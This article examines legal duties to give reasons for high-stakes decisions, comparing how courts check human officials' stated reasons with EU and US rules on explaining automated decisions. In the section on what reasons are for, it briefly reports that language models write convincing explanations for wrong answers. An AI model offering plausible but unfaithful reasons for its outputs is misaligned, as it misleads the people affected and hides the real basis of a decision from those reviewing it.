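# Explanation requirements for high-stakes AI decisions, and how reliably people explain their own

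## What it means for a decision to come with reasons

Explanation requirements oblige whoever makes a decision about a person to tell that person the reasons for it. They bind courts, public agencies and lenders in many countries, and lawmakers have begun to extend them to decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or influence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on an AI system's output. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what such an explanation must contain, and about whether human decision-makers, who have had similar duties for much longer, fulfill them.

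The word "reasons" is part of the trouble because it covers several things. A refused loan, a common example in this literature, shows the differences well.

### A refused loan

A woman applies to her bank for a loan, and the bank's scoring system gives her application a score below the cut-off. The loan officer can see her file and the score, but not how one led to the other. The officer sends her a refusal, and she writes back to ask why.

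The officer could explain what caused the refusal by telling her that the balances on her two credit cards lowered her score more than anything else in the application. He could explain why the bank had the right to refuse: a lender must check that a borrower can repay, the bank's policy caps repayments at a fixed share of income, and hers would have exceeded it. Or he could tell her to pay off one of the cards and apply again.

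The first answer is an explanation, an account of what caused a decision. The answer about the cap is a justification, an account of why a decision is right under the applicable rules and facts, whatever caused it. The advice about the card concerns recourse, a change the affected person can make that would reverse the decision. Recourse advice usually starts from a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the typical form: the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant earned $5,000 more. Some counterfactuals offer no recourse. In an example from Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. She can cancel her credit cards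 but cannot become younger, though she might use what she learned in a complaint about age discrimination.

All three answers to the loan applicant can be true together. But suppose the scoring system had learned to mark down people from her postcode, and this accounted for most of her low score. The officer, looking through the file for something to write, still cites her credit card debt. His letter contains the bank's stated reasons, meaning the reasons a decision-maker gives for a decision. They are plausible, meaning that a reader finds them convincing, and the applicant is convinced because she knows what she owes. They are not faithful, because faithful reasons name the factors that actually determined the decision. If she follows the advice and pays off a card, then applies again from the same address, she gets the same letter.

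A justification is a separate account from an explanation, but sometimes it cannot be complete until somebody knows the explanation. If her repayments really would have broken the cap, the bank had a good ground for refusing her, whatever went on inside the scoring system. But some legal rules depend on what caused a decision. Huang and Grote note that a postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are heavily segregated. A bank that refused her because of her postcode may therefore have broken discrimination law, even if her debts would have led to a refusal anyway.

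Not all writers use "explanation" and "justification" in these senses. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) makes the same distinction between what led to a decision and what makes it right, but counts the explanation as one part of the justification. Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for whether an institution should be using a model on anybody at all. Górski argues for a broad "right to explanation", but much of what he wants the bank to hand over is justification: the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

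### How a judge gets there and how she defends it

Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone actually arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is how that person or anyone else defends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry links the terms to Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1938, and the sharpest statement of the idea to Karl Popper. For Popper, how a theory occurs to a scientist may interest psychologists but has no bearing on the logic of science, which concerns only whether the theory stands up to testing.

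Legal theorists adopted the distinction. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, traces its influence in law to Richard Wasserstrom, who used it to ease a long dispute about judging. Formalists described judging as reasoning from legal rules, while the American realists pointed to everything else that influences a judge. Wasserstrom suggested that the formalists had been studying justification and the realists discovery, so both could be right.

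*The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929) gives a realist's account of how a judge decides. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, admitted that in hard cases he read everything, brooded, and waited for a hunch. In one such case, a patent dispute, one side insisted that the device showed invention of the highest order, and the other that it was a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would give his mind time, and that if there was a flash of invention in the device, he expected an answering flash. When it came, he found invention and infringement, and then wrote an opinion to support the hunch. By his account, the result pleased the lawyer who believed in hunches, and the written reasoning won over the one who did not.

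Hutcheson was half joking (he borrows the voice of a judge in Rabelais who decides cases by throwing dice), and one judge's recollections are thin evidence about judges in general. But they illustrate the difference between discovery and justification very well. The hunch is how he discovered his decision and the opinion is how he justified it, and the opinion could be sound patent law without mentioning the hunch.

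It is less obvious whether the opinion was also faithful, because its text would read the same either way. If Hutcheson's hunch came from the features of the device that the opinion cited, then the opinion named what moved him, even though he could not observe this himself. If the hunch came from one lawyer's manner, the opinion unintentionally misstated the cause.

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, quotes the legal philosopher Martin Golding as saying that it is regrettable when a judge does not hold the reasons he gives, but that whether the decision is justifiable depends on how well it is reasoned. Górski applies this idea to machines. He argues that nobody asks a judge to report which neurons fired or where her mind wandered, and that a bank customer has as little use for a table of the model's internal numbers.

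Other writers doubt that the two contexts can be separated so cleanly. Silveira draws on Bruce Anderson, who studied judges' descriptions of their own work and concluded that testing a possible ruling produces new insights, so defending a decision is partly a way of finding it. Silveira proposes looking separately at the reasons, acts and processes within each context, rather than treating each context as a single block. Reaching a result and setting out the grounds for it are clearly different acts, but they may involve the same reasons, as when a judge cites the precedent that persuaded her.

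### What reasons are for

Many decisions are made without stated reasons. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial rulings come with little or no reasoning, and a trial judge who says "overruled" to an objection rarely elaborates. But people seem to want reasons. Schwartzman cites a report by Ruth Bader Ginsburg from her time on the federal appeals court in Washington. The court offered an immediate ruling to parties willing to forgo a written opinion, and in nearly five years no litigant accepted.

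Some purposes of giving reasons require the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they helped produce the decision. For others, the reasons only need to be valid, meaning that they support the decision under the rules and facts, whether or not they helped produce it.

One purpose of requiring reasons is to restrain the decision-maker. According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, people who know they will have to write reasons take more care, work more slowly, and consider what colleagues and reviewers will think of the result. A duty to give valid reasons rules out any outcome that nobody could defend, but it doesn't constrain a choice between two defensible outcomes. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant can refuse her by citing the cap, then approve her neighbour by citing the bank's power to waive it. Both letters are valid, and his dislike would be revealed only if the letters had to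 be faithful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that this restraint is largely lost with a scoring system, because the prospect of having to give reasons doesn't change how the system computes a score. They allow that it might influence the people who design and run the system, but suspect that the effect is small.

Reasons also expose some errors. If the letter states the wrong income or misreads the bank's own policy, the applicant can see that for herself. But a reader can check the reasoning about credit cards line by line without discovering that the postcode played a part. Schwartzman likewise argues that when judges publish reasons they do not hold, critics debate those reasons and the actual grounds go unexamined.

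Appealing a decision, the purpose that people affected by decisions mention most directly, divides in much the same way. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said a participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people see automated decisions. Another observed that a good explanation might show there was nothing to appeal. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), one can challenge a stated reason by disputing its validity or by bringing up other reasons that override it. An applicant can do either even if the stated reasons are unfaithful, but to argue that the decision rested on something the law forbids, she needs to know what it rested on. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job-seeker with bipolar disorder whose applications employers screened with a personality test. His discrimination claim required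 a particular counterfactual to be true, that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He also had to show that the illness explained the score and that it had no real bearing on how he would do the job.

A challenge may therefore require both kinds of account. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, holds that a person contesting an automated decision needs its reasons, normative basis and logic. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that people can contest a rule or an input only if someone recorded it.

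How well valid reasons guide future decisions depends on who is using them. Lawyers and lower courts who read an appeal ruling can follow the published rule whatever the judges' actual motives, so valid reasons serve them well enough. A loan applicant planning her next application is worse off. Huang and Grote observe that recourse assumes the advice is faithful to the model and the model's decision was acceptable in the first place. They also find that the facts useful for recourse hardly overlap with those useful for a challenge, because the grounds the law forbids are mostly things a person cannot easily change, such as race or age. A bank that sends her only one counterfactual will probably give her facts useful for one purpose but not the other.

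Respect is the hardest purpose to define. Schwartzman argues that judges wield the force of the state, and that using force on people without offering reasons they could understand and assess treats them as less than rational. He asks judges to be sincere, which means they must believe that the reasons they give are sufficient. This is a weaker demand than faithfulness. In a footnote, he concludes that a speaker who is mistaken about what she really believes is not insincere. A judge with a bias she doesn't know about could therefore fully meet his requirement and still give reasons that had little to do with her ruling.

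Reasons also make people more willing to accept a decision, even if the reasons are merely plausible. This worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues more than anything else on their list. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They add that language models (AI systems that write text and can both make a decision and give reasons for it) produce convincing explanations for wrong answers.

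### The two arguments

The dispute concerns high-stakes decisions, those with a serious effect on someone's rights, health or livelihood. The AI Act's right to an explanation uses a similar test: the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider the impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. Five areas supply most of the examples:

- courts, where some American judges see a computed risk of reoffending before they sentence;
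- credit, which decides who can borrow and sometimes who can get housing or a telephone contract;
- public benefits, where Dutch authorities relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination against families claiming childcare support;
- hiring, as in Behm's case;
- medicine, where a doctor owes the patient an explanation before treatment, and where developers have used the cost of past care as a poor stand-in for how ill someone is.

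In many of these cases a person signs the final decision, as the loan officer did, but that does not make the reasons easier to find. Huang and Grote point out that the applicant then has to learn both what the model computed and what the human did with it.

The case for requiring reasons runs as follows.

1. Whoever makes a high-stakes decision about a person owes her legally adequate reasons, good enough for her to understand the decision, check it against the rules and challenge it.
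2. Some AI systems make or shape high-stakes decisions but cannot supply such reasons.
3. Therefore those systems should not make or shape high-stakes decisions until they can.

Górski's work on credit supports the first premise. He argues that a lender that sends a customer technical output she cannot use has complied only on paper, and he calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Wasserman Rozen and colleagues support the second premise, contending that the explanation techniques they reviewed in 2023 gave experts clues to a model's behaviour but gave lay people very little. They infer that regulators should reconsider the right to an explanation, and they do not draw the conclusion in line 3.

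The reply starts from people and goes back to a 2019 paper by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan. Hill sets it out in premises close to these, then attacks it, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*.

4. Human decision-makers often cannot give faithful reasons for their decisions, and what they offer is often a rationalisation after the fact.
5. Opaque AI systems are, or easily could be, at least as transparent as that.
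6. If people are transparent enough to make high-stakes decisions, then so is a machine that is at least as transparent.
7. Therefore the demand that opaque AI systems be more transparent is mistaken.

Premise 4 has support from administrative law. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) accepts that an agency's explanation should reflect its actual reasons, but observes that rules requiring this achieve little with human officials because their reasoning is so hard to see.

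Premises 2, 4 and 5 are claims about what machines and people can do, so experiments can provide evidence about them. Premises 1 and 6 are about what people are owed. The argument also depends heavily on what "legally adequate" means in premise 1. If the reasons need only be valid, premise 4 loses most of its force, because a loan officer who has no idea what swayed him can still write a sound justification, and a language model may be able to write one too. If the reasons must be faithful, premise 4 is a serious problem for the loan officer and Judge Hutcheson as well as for the machine.

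## What the law asks of human decision-makers, and how it checks their reasons

Most officials who make decisions about people must state reasons that would support the decision, but courts seldom ask whether those reasons led to it. Judges look for the real reason mainly when someone gives them grounds to suspect an unlawful one, such as race. Some very serious decisions require no stated reasons.

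### The duty to give reasons

Lawyers usually treat the duty as part of fairness. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane, for whom a fair hearing includes the right to a decision that takes proper account of the evidence and answers the parties' arguments.

American federal agencies must give reasons for their decisions because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Chief Justice John Roberts restated the test in the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). A court checks whether the official examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts and the choice. If so, the decision stands, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

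Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. The EU's courts treat inadequate reasons and wrong reasons as separate defects, so they can annul a decision because its explanation is inadequate, without deciding whether the decision was correct.

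English judges have never recognised a general duty on officials to give reasons, but statutes and rules of fairness create one in many situations. For example, since 2014 a council officer who grants a permission or licence under delegated powers must record the reasons in writing, along with any alternatives considered and rejected (Planning Law Blog, 2017). The usual test for adequate reasons comes from a 2004 planning case, and the Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of Ellis) v Secretary of State* (2020) quotes it for immigration. The reasons must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached the decision and how they resolved the main points in dispute. They can be short and need not mention every consideration. A challenger wins only if the poor reasoning has caused her real prejudice.

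In practice, the court reads the decision letter to check that it is intelligible, covers the main issues and leaves no substantial doubt about whether there was a legal error. A letter can pass all three tests without giving the reasons that actually led to the decision, although the duty to explain "why the matter was decided as it was" seems to require them.

The Supreme Court of India came closer to asking for faithfulness in *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), where it faulted a consumer tribunal for dismissing a case without reasons. The judges held that even administrative bodies must record reasons if their decisions harm someone's interests, and they refused to accept "rubber-stamp reasons". They also asked for candour, since nobody can tell whether a judge is following precedent if she is not open about how she decided. But candour is much harder to check than completeness,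 because an appeal court that receives a well-written order usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Decisions that need no reasons

Jurors in English and American criminal trials don't have to explain their verdict, even when it leads to a life sentence, and American courts generally bar them from testifying about how they reached it. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors reported after a fraud trial that members of the jury had drunk at lunch, used marijuana and cocaine, and slept through afternoons of evidence. The Supreme Court would not let them testify about it. Thirty years later, in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado*, the Court made an exception for evidence that a juror clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict. A juror in that case had told the others that he thought the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican.

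In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons for their verdict as long as the accused can understand it in some other way, for instance from precise questions that the judge put to the jury. The questions in Taxquet's murder trial were too vague for that, so the court ruled in his favor.

Courts also reject appeals without explanation. The US Supreme Court rejects thousands of petitions a year and almost never says why. India's Supreme Court dismisses many requests for special leave to appeal in the same way, despite what it wrote in *Kranti*. The federal appeals court that hears American patent cases can affirm a judgment in one line under its own rules.

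Each of these can be defended. A person who is refused leave to appeal often has a reasoned judgment from the court below, and a defendant has at least seen the evidence the jury saw. Still, the law makes large exceptions to the premise that people are owed reasons for high-stakes decisions, including a jury's decision to convict.

### Holding officials to their first reasons

American administrative law has an unusually strict rule on whether an official can change her reasons after giving them. The rule comes from a dispute about shares.

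The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had to approve the reorganisation of a utility holding company. While the Commission was reviewing the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, enough to give them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that they had bought openly, honestly and at a fair price, but refused to let them convert those shares as other shareholders could. Its stated reason was that judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

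In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order that stopped a company's managers from profiting on stock they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had based the order on earlier court decisions, but Justice Felix Frankfurter found that those decisions did not forbid such purchases. The Commission's lawyers also offered a better reason, drawn from its experience of how much power managers have over a reorganisation. Frankfurter wouldn't uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. He held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency used.

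Frankfurter reasoned that because Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission, a court that supplied a better reason would be making the Commission's decision for it. That argument doesn't apply between courts, and he left in place the rule that an appeals court affirms a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds Congress never stated. American courts therefore hold agencies to their stated reasons in a way that they don't hold trial judges or legislators.

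After the managers' victory, the Commission reconsidered, adopted the reasoning about managers' power, and refused them again. In 1947 the US Supreme Court upheld the new order. It examined whether the evidence and the statute supported the new reasons, but not whether those reasons had persuaded the commissioners or whether they had wanted the same result all along and looked for a sounder way to justify it.

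English courts apply a similar rule, and the leading case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Ermakov moved to London from Greece and applied to Westminster council for emergency housing. According to the case note *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, the council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply, and refused him. When he challenged the refusal, an officer swore that the refusal letter had not given the true reason, which was that Ermakov had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal declined to admit this evidence and held that Ermakov was entitled to have the decision quashed.

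If the officer was telling the truth, the court rejected a faithful explanation and held the council to its original, unfaithful one. That still makes sense, because an official who could change reasons after a challenge would pick whichever one survived it, and a judge would have little means of telling a correction from an invention. The applicant would also have spent his effort answering the wrong point. Holding officials to the reasons they gave at the time of the decision gives them a motive to write down the real ones, but it doesn't detect the officials who don't.

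The rule has softer edges than *Ermakov* suggests. Michael Ellis, a Jamaican who had lived in Britain under two three-year grants of leave, applied for permanent leave under a policy that "normally" gave it to people in his position. The Home Office gave him three more years instead. On the policy, its letter said only that he continued to meet the requirements. After he obtained permission to sue, a second letter added that the Home Office would not grant settlement because of his criminal record. His lawyer called this an attempt to bolster a bad decision, and the government's lawyer called it an elucidation. The Upper Tribunal listed four situations in which an official may rely on such later reasons:

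- they elucidate the reasons already given;
- they amount to a fresh decision;
- they deal with material that the official did not have the first time;
- they admit that the first decision was flawed and replace it with a new one to the same effect.

Elucidation is the only route that is supposed to tell the reader more about how the official reached the original decision. The other routes let the official decide again. A claimant who proves that the first decision was unlawful will still usually get nothing if a lawful decision would very likely have had much the same outcome.

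### Questions an official need not answer

A court could find out whether reasons are faithful by questioning the person who gave them. American courts normally refuse to do this, following the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), another opinion by Frankfurter.

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court threw the order out in 1938 for procedural defects, and the Secretary wrote to the *New York Times* to complain. A year later he issued a new order for the disputed period with the same rates. The agencies had some reason to suspect that he had made up his mind beforehand, and the trial court let their lawyers question him on the stand about how much of the enormous record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The lawyers also emphasised that he had disregarded a memorandum from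 one of his own officials that favoured the agencies.

Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer the questions. Examining a judge this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", he reasoned, and an official who decides cases deserves the same respect. He also found that the letter did not disqualify the Secretary, since strong views do not stop a conscientious person from judging fairly.

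The comparison with judges shows that the gap is deliberate. If a litigant suspected that Judge Hutcheson's hunch about the patent came from one lawyer's manner, she could not have made him testify about it. She could have appealed, but the appeal court would have read the opinion.

*Morgan* has an exception for cases with what later judges called a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". For decades, the exception rarely helped litigants challenging federal agencies. Litigants who alleged discrimination had more success in getting courts to look for decision-makers' real reasons.

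### Looking for a forbidden motive

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job in a round of layoffs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. He then joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a procedure that American courts still use to test employers' stated reasons.

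1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, applied for a job he was qualified for, and was turned down while the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for rejecting him. It doesn't have to prove the reason at this step.
3. The applicant tries to show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

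An American employer generally doesn't have to give a rejected applicant reasons, so those reasons may first come out at the second step. At the third step, judges test them against the employer's conduct. The Supreme Court suggested checking whether McDonnell Douglas had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. If it had, the protest could not fully account for the decision. Judges also look at whether an employer has changed its story. Both kinds of evidence help show what the employer would have done if the applicant had been white, so judges can use them without access to anyone's mind. The trial court eventually believed the company, and Green lost.

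An employee can prove that an employer's stated reason was false and still lose a discrimination case. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, persuaded the trial judge that the reasons given for his dismissal were untrue. But the judge thought personal dislike might explain the dismissal as well as race did, and ruled against him. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that a false reason allows but does not require a finding of discrimination. Similarly, if a loan officer refuses an applicant out of dislike, discrimination law applies only if the dislike has to do with something like her race or sex.

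A similar three-step test applies to jury selection. American lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason. At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor used his strikes to remove all four Black people from the pool, and an all-white jury convicted Batson. The Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that once the defence shows signs of racial selection, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for each strike, and the judge must decide whether the reasons are genuine.

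The middle step is very easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man for his long hair, moustache and goatee, and the Court held that a reason at this stage need not be plausible so long as it isn't about race. The outcome then depends on whether the judge believes the reason. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Court told judges to compare the jurors the prosecutor struck with those he kept. It also refused to let courts replace a failed explanation with a better one of their own, much as Frankfurter had refused in *Chenery*.

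The comparison can be strong evidence against a prosecutor when the numbers are large, but most defendants have only one trial and a handful of strikes to compare. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders, with the same lead prosecutor, who struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he had the chance to strike. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five Black people it struck a total of 145 questions, and the eleven white people who served a total of 12. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2019.

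European Union courts have a similar inquiry, called misuse of powers. They will annul a measure if objective evidence shows that the institution adopted it mainly for a purpose other than the stated one, but they seldom find such evidence.

Human decision-makers therefore face two standards. For an ordinary decision, courts want valid reasons recorded at the time and do not examine what the official was actually thinking. When there is evidence of a forbidden motive, they ask for something closer to faithful reasons, though usually only to establish whether the forbidden factor influenced the decision. So the objection that people often cannot give faithful reasons is strongest in discrimination cases, where courts do examine motive.

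### The census question

The decision to ask everyone about citizenship in the 2020 US census does not fit this division well. When Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced it in 2018, the only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States and campaign groups sued because they feared that immigrants would not reply.

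Roberts first asked whether the decision was reasonable. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records, which would have required it to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census included a citizenship question. The Bureau also predicted that the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it could not rule out other causes for the pattern behind that prediction. Ross had weighed these points and explained his choice. The US Supreme Court held that, by the usual test, the decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

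The Court then considered whether Ross's stated reason was his real one. The government had already admitted in an extra memorandum that Ross had been considering the question before any request arrived. That admission led to the release of more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. They showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, and they contained no sign that voting rights interested him. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office at the Department of Justice, but both attempts failed. Eventually Ross contacted the Attorney General himself, and the request came in a letter that Commerce staff had helped to write.

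Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that courts cannot reject a decision for that. But the only stated reason in this case "seems to have been contrived", and he sent the decision back without identifying the real reason or finding an unlawful one. The ruling therefore goes beyond checking for forbidden motives, but it requires only that at least one of an agency's stated reasons had something to do with the decision.

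The justices were divided even on that. According to the breakdown of votes published by Willamette University (2019), four justices joined Roberts in finding the decision reasonable, and the other four joined him in finding the reason contrived. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that courts had any authority to ask whether Ross had given "his only reasons or his real reasons".

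Roberts left Ross free to try again with a genuine justification, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done in the 1940s. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that he had little time, because the government had told the courts it needed to finalise the form by the end of June 2019. The administration gave up in July, as much because of the printing deadline as because of the reasons Ross had given, and the census went out without the question.

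### How often courts catch an unfaithful reason

In the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the US Supreme Court had never before struck down an agency's decision because its stated reason was a pretext. He expected successful challenges to remain extremely rare, since an agency's own record will hardly ever prove that its stated reason played no part. As a dissenter, he had reason to stress how novel the ruling was, but the majority cited no earlier example. The rarity is poor evidence that officials are honest, because Ross's explanation would have passed without the extra memorandum and the 12,000 pages.

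Challenges to jury strikes are far more common and fail almost as often. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (Semel et al., 2020) reviewed almost 700 decisions by California's intermediate appeal courts between 2006 and 2018 and found that the judges had recognised a *Batson* error in fewer than 3%. Some of those objections were presumably weak, and the figure leaves out any that trial judges upheld. But a prosecutor only has to give a reason that is not about race, and a trial judge who rejects it is in effect accusing her of lying.

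Under a 2018 Washington court rule and a similar 2020 California law, judges can disallow a lawyer's strike of a juror without finding that the lawyer meant to discriminate. Under both, certain common explanations, such as the juror's distrust of the police, are presumed invalid. In Washington, the judge asks whether an objective observer who knows that bias can be unconscious could see race as a factor in the strike, so a prosecutor can lose even if she sincerely believes her own explanation.

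## Working out which explanation the law requires of an automated decision

Someone who wants to know why a computer refused her must first find a law that entitles her to ask. No single law covers every automated decision, and the laws that exist differ on what a company must disclose. Five questions, taken in order, usually settle what she can demand:

1. Did software make the decision, or did it help a person make it?
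2. Which law covers this kind of decision?
3. Who must give the explanation?
4. What must the explanation contain?
5. What may the company or agency keep secret?

European and American law both require a lender to name the factors it actually used in a credit decision. This is stricter than the usual rules for human officials.

### Was the decision automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats decisions that software makes alone differently from those in which a person takes a real part. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step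 in, give their side and contest the result.

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on whatever the software produced, or by splitting the work between two firms. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the second approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score estimating how likely someone is to repay. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but didn't tell her how it had weighted her data. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

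According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the argument was about whether a score could be a decision, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced it automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for the rule to apply. The CJEU looked at how banks used the scores. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

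The test therefore depends on what people do with a score. A bank has a decent argument that its staff make the decisions if they approve a third of the applicants below the cut-off, but not if they approve one in two hundred. An applicant can't know how often staff approve people below the cut-off unless someone makes the bank produce the figures.

Courts have yet to decide how far this reasoning extends. In one pending case, an Austrian consumer association is suing an online shop whose system withholds payment options such as instalments from customers with poor credit ratings. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the CJEU must decide whether this counts as automated decision-making. Another case concerns a court-appointed expert in Bulgaria who used software to produce his report and checked its calculations against his own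 knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* applies the SCHUFA test to this case and concludes that a human signature on such a report "proves very little".

Human involvement matters less under other laws. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever assessing a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. American credit law requires reasons for a refusal whether a person or a computer decided.

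### Which law covers it?

For an ordinary consumer loan in the EU, the directive is the most specific law. Article 18(8) gives the borrower a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, and member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The GDPR applies much more widely. It covers automated decisions about loans, phone contracts, jobs and benefits if they meet the conditions in Article 22.

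Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the decision. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the courts. Most medical AI is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so patients usually cannot use Article 86.

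Article 86 is also a fallback that applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. It matters more to a job applicant whose employer ranked her with software and then had a manager choose. If the manager really exercised judgment, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, so her right to an explanation comes from Article 86.

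She may not be able to use it yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council approved an amendment known as the AI Omnibus in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to August 2028. Article 86 is not among those duties and belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, which had a general start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the chapter with the postponed duties. A company can therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation before December 2027.

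The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword the article to make clear that a company can rely on an automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

The first case to reach the CJEU on Article 86 is unpromising, because it concerns billing software, which is not on the Annex III list and may not be AI at all. Yettel, a Bulgarian phone company, sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that the company's automatic calculation of his fees fell under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia District Court sent the CJEU seventeen questions, listed in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), including whether a judge can demand the source code. It sent further questions about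 the dispute in July 2025, but the CJEU rejected them that December in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) because the Sofia court had not supplied enough information. The original case was still open in May 2026, when Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, predicted that neither it nor the case about the expert's report could succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet.

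The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has a strong one for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, and Regulation B sets out the details. Lenders have therefore had to explain computed credit scores for decades.

Colorado legislators tried to cover more kinds of decision with a 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. It would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and lending, and how far an AI system had contributed. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to start on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to describe in plain language the system's part in an adverse decision.

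### Who must explain?

The SCHUFA ruling also settled who must explain a credit score. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had computed the score. SCHUFA knew but would not have had to explain it to her. By treating the score as a decision, the CJEU put the duty to explain on the firm that had the information.

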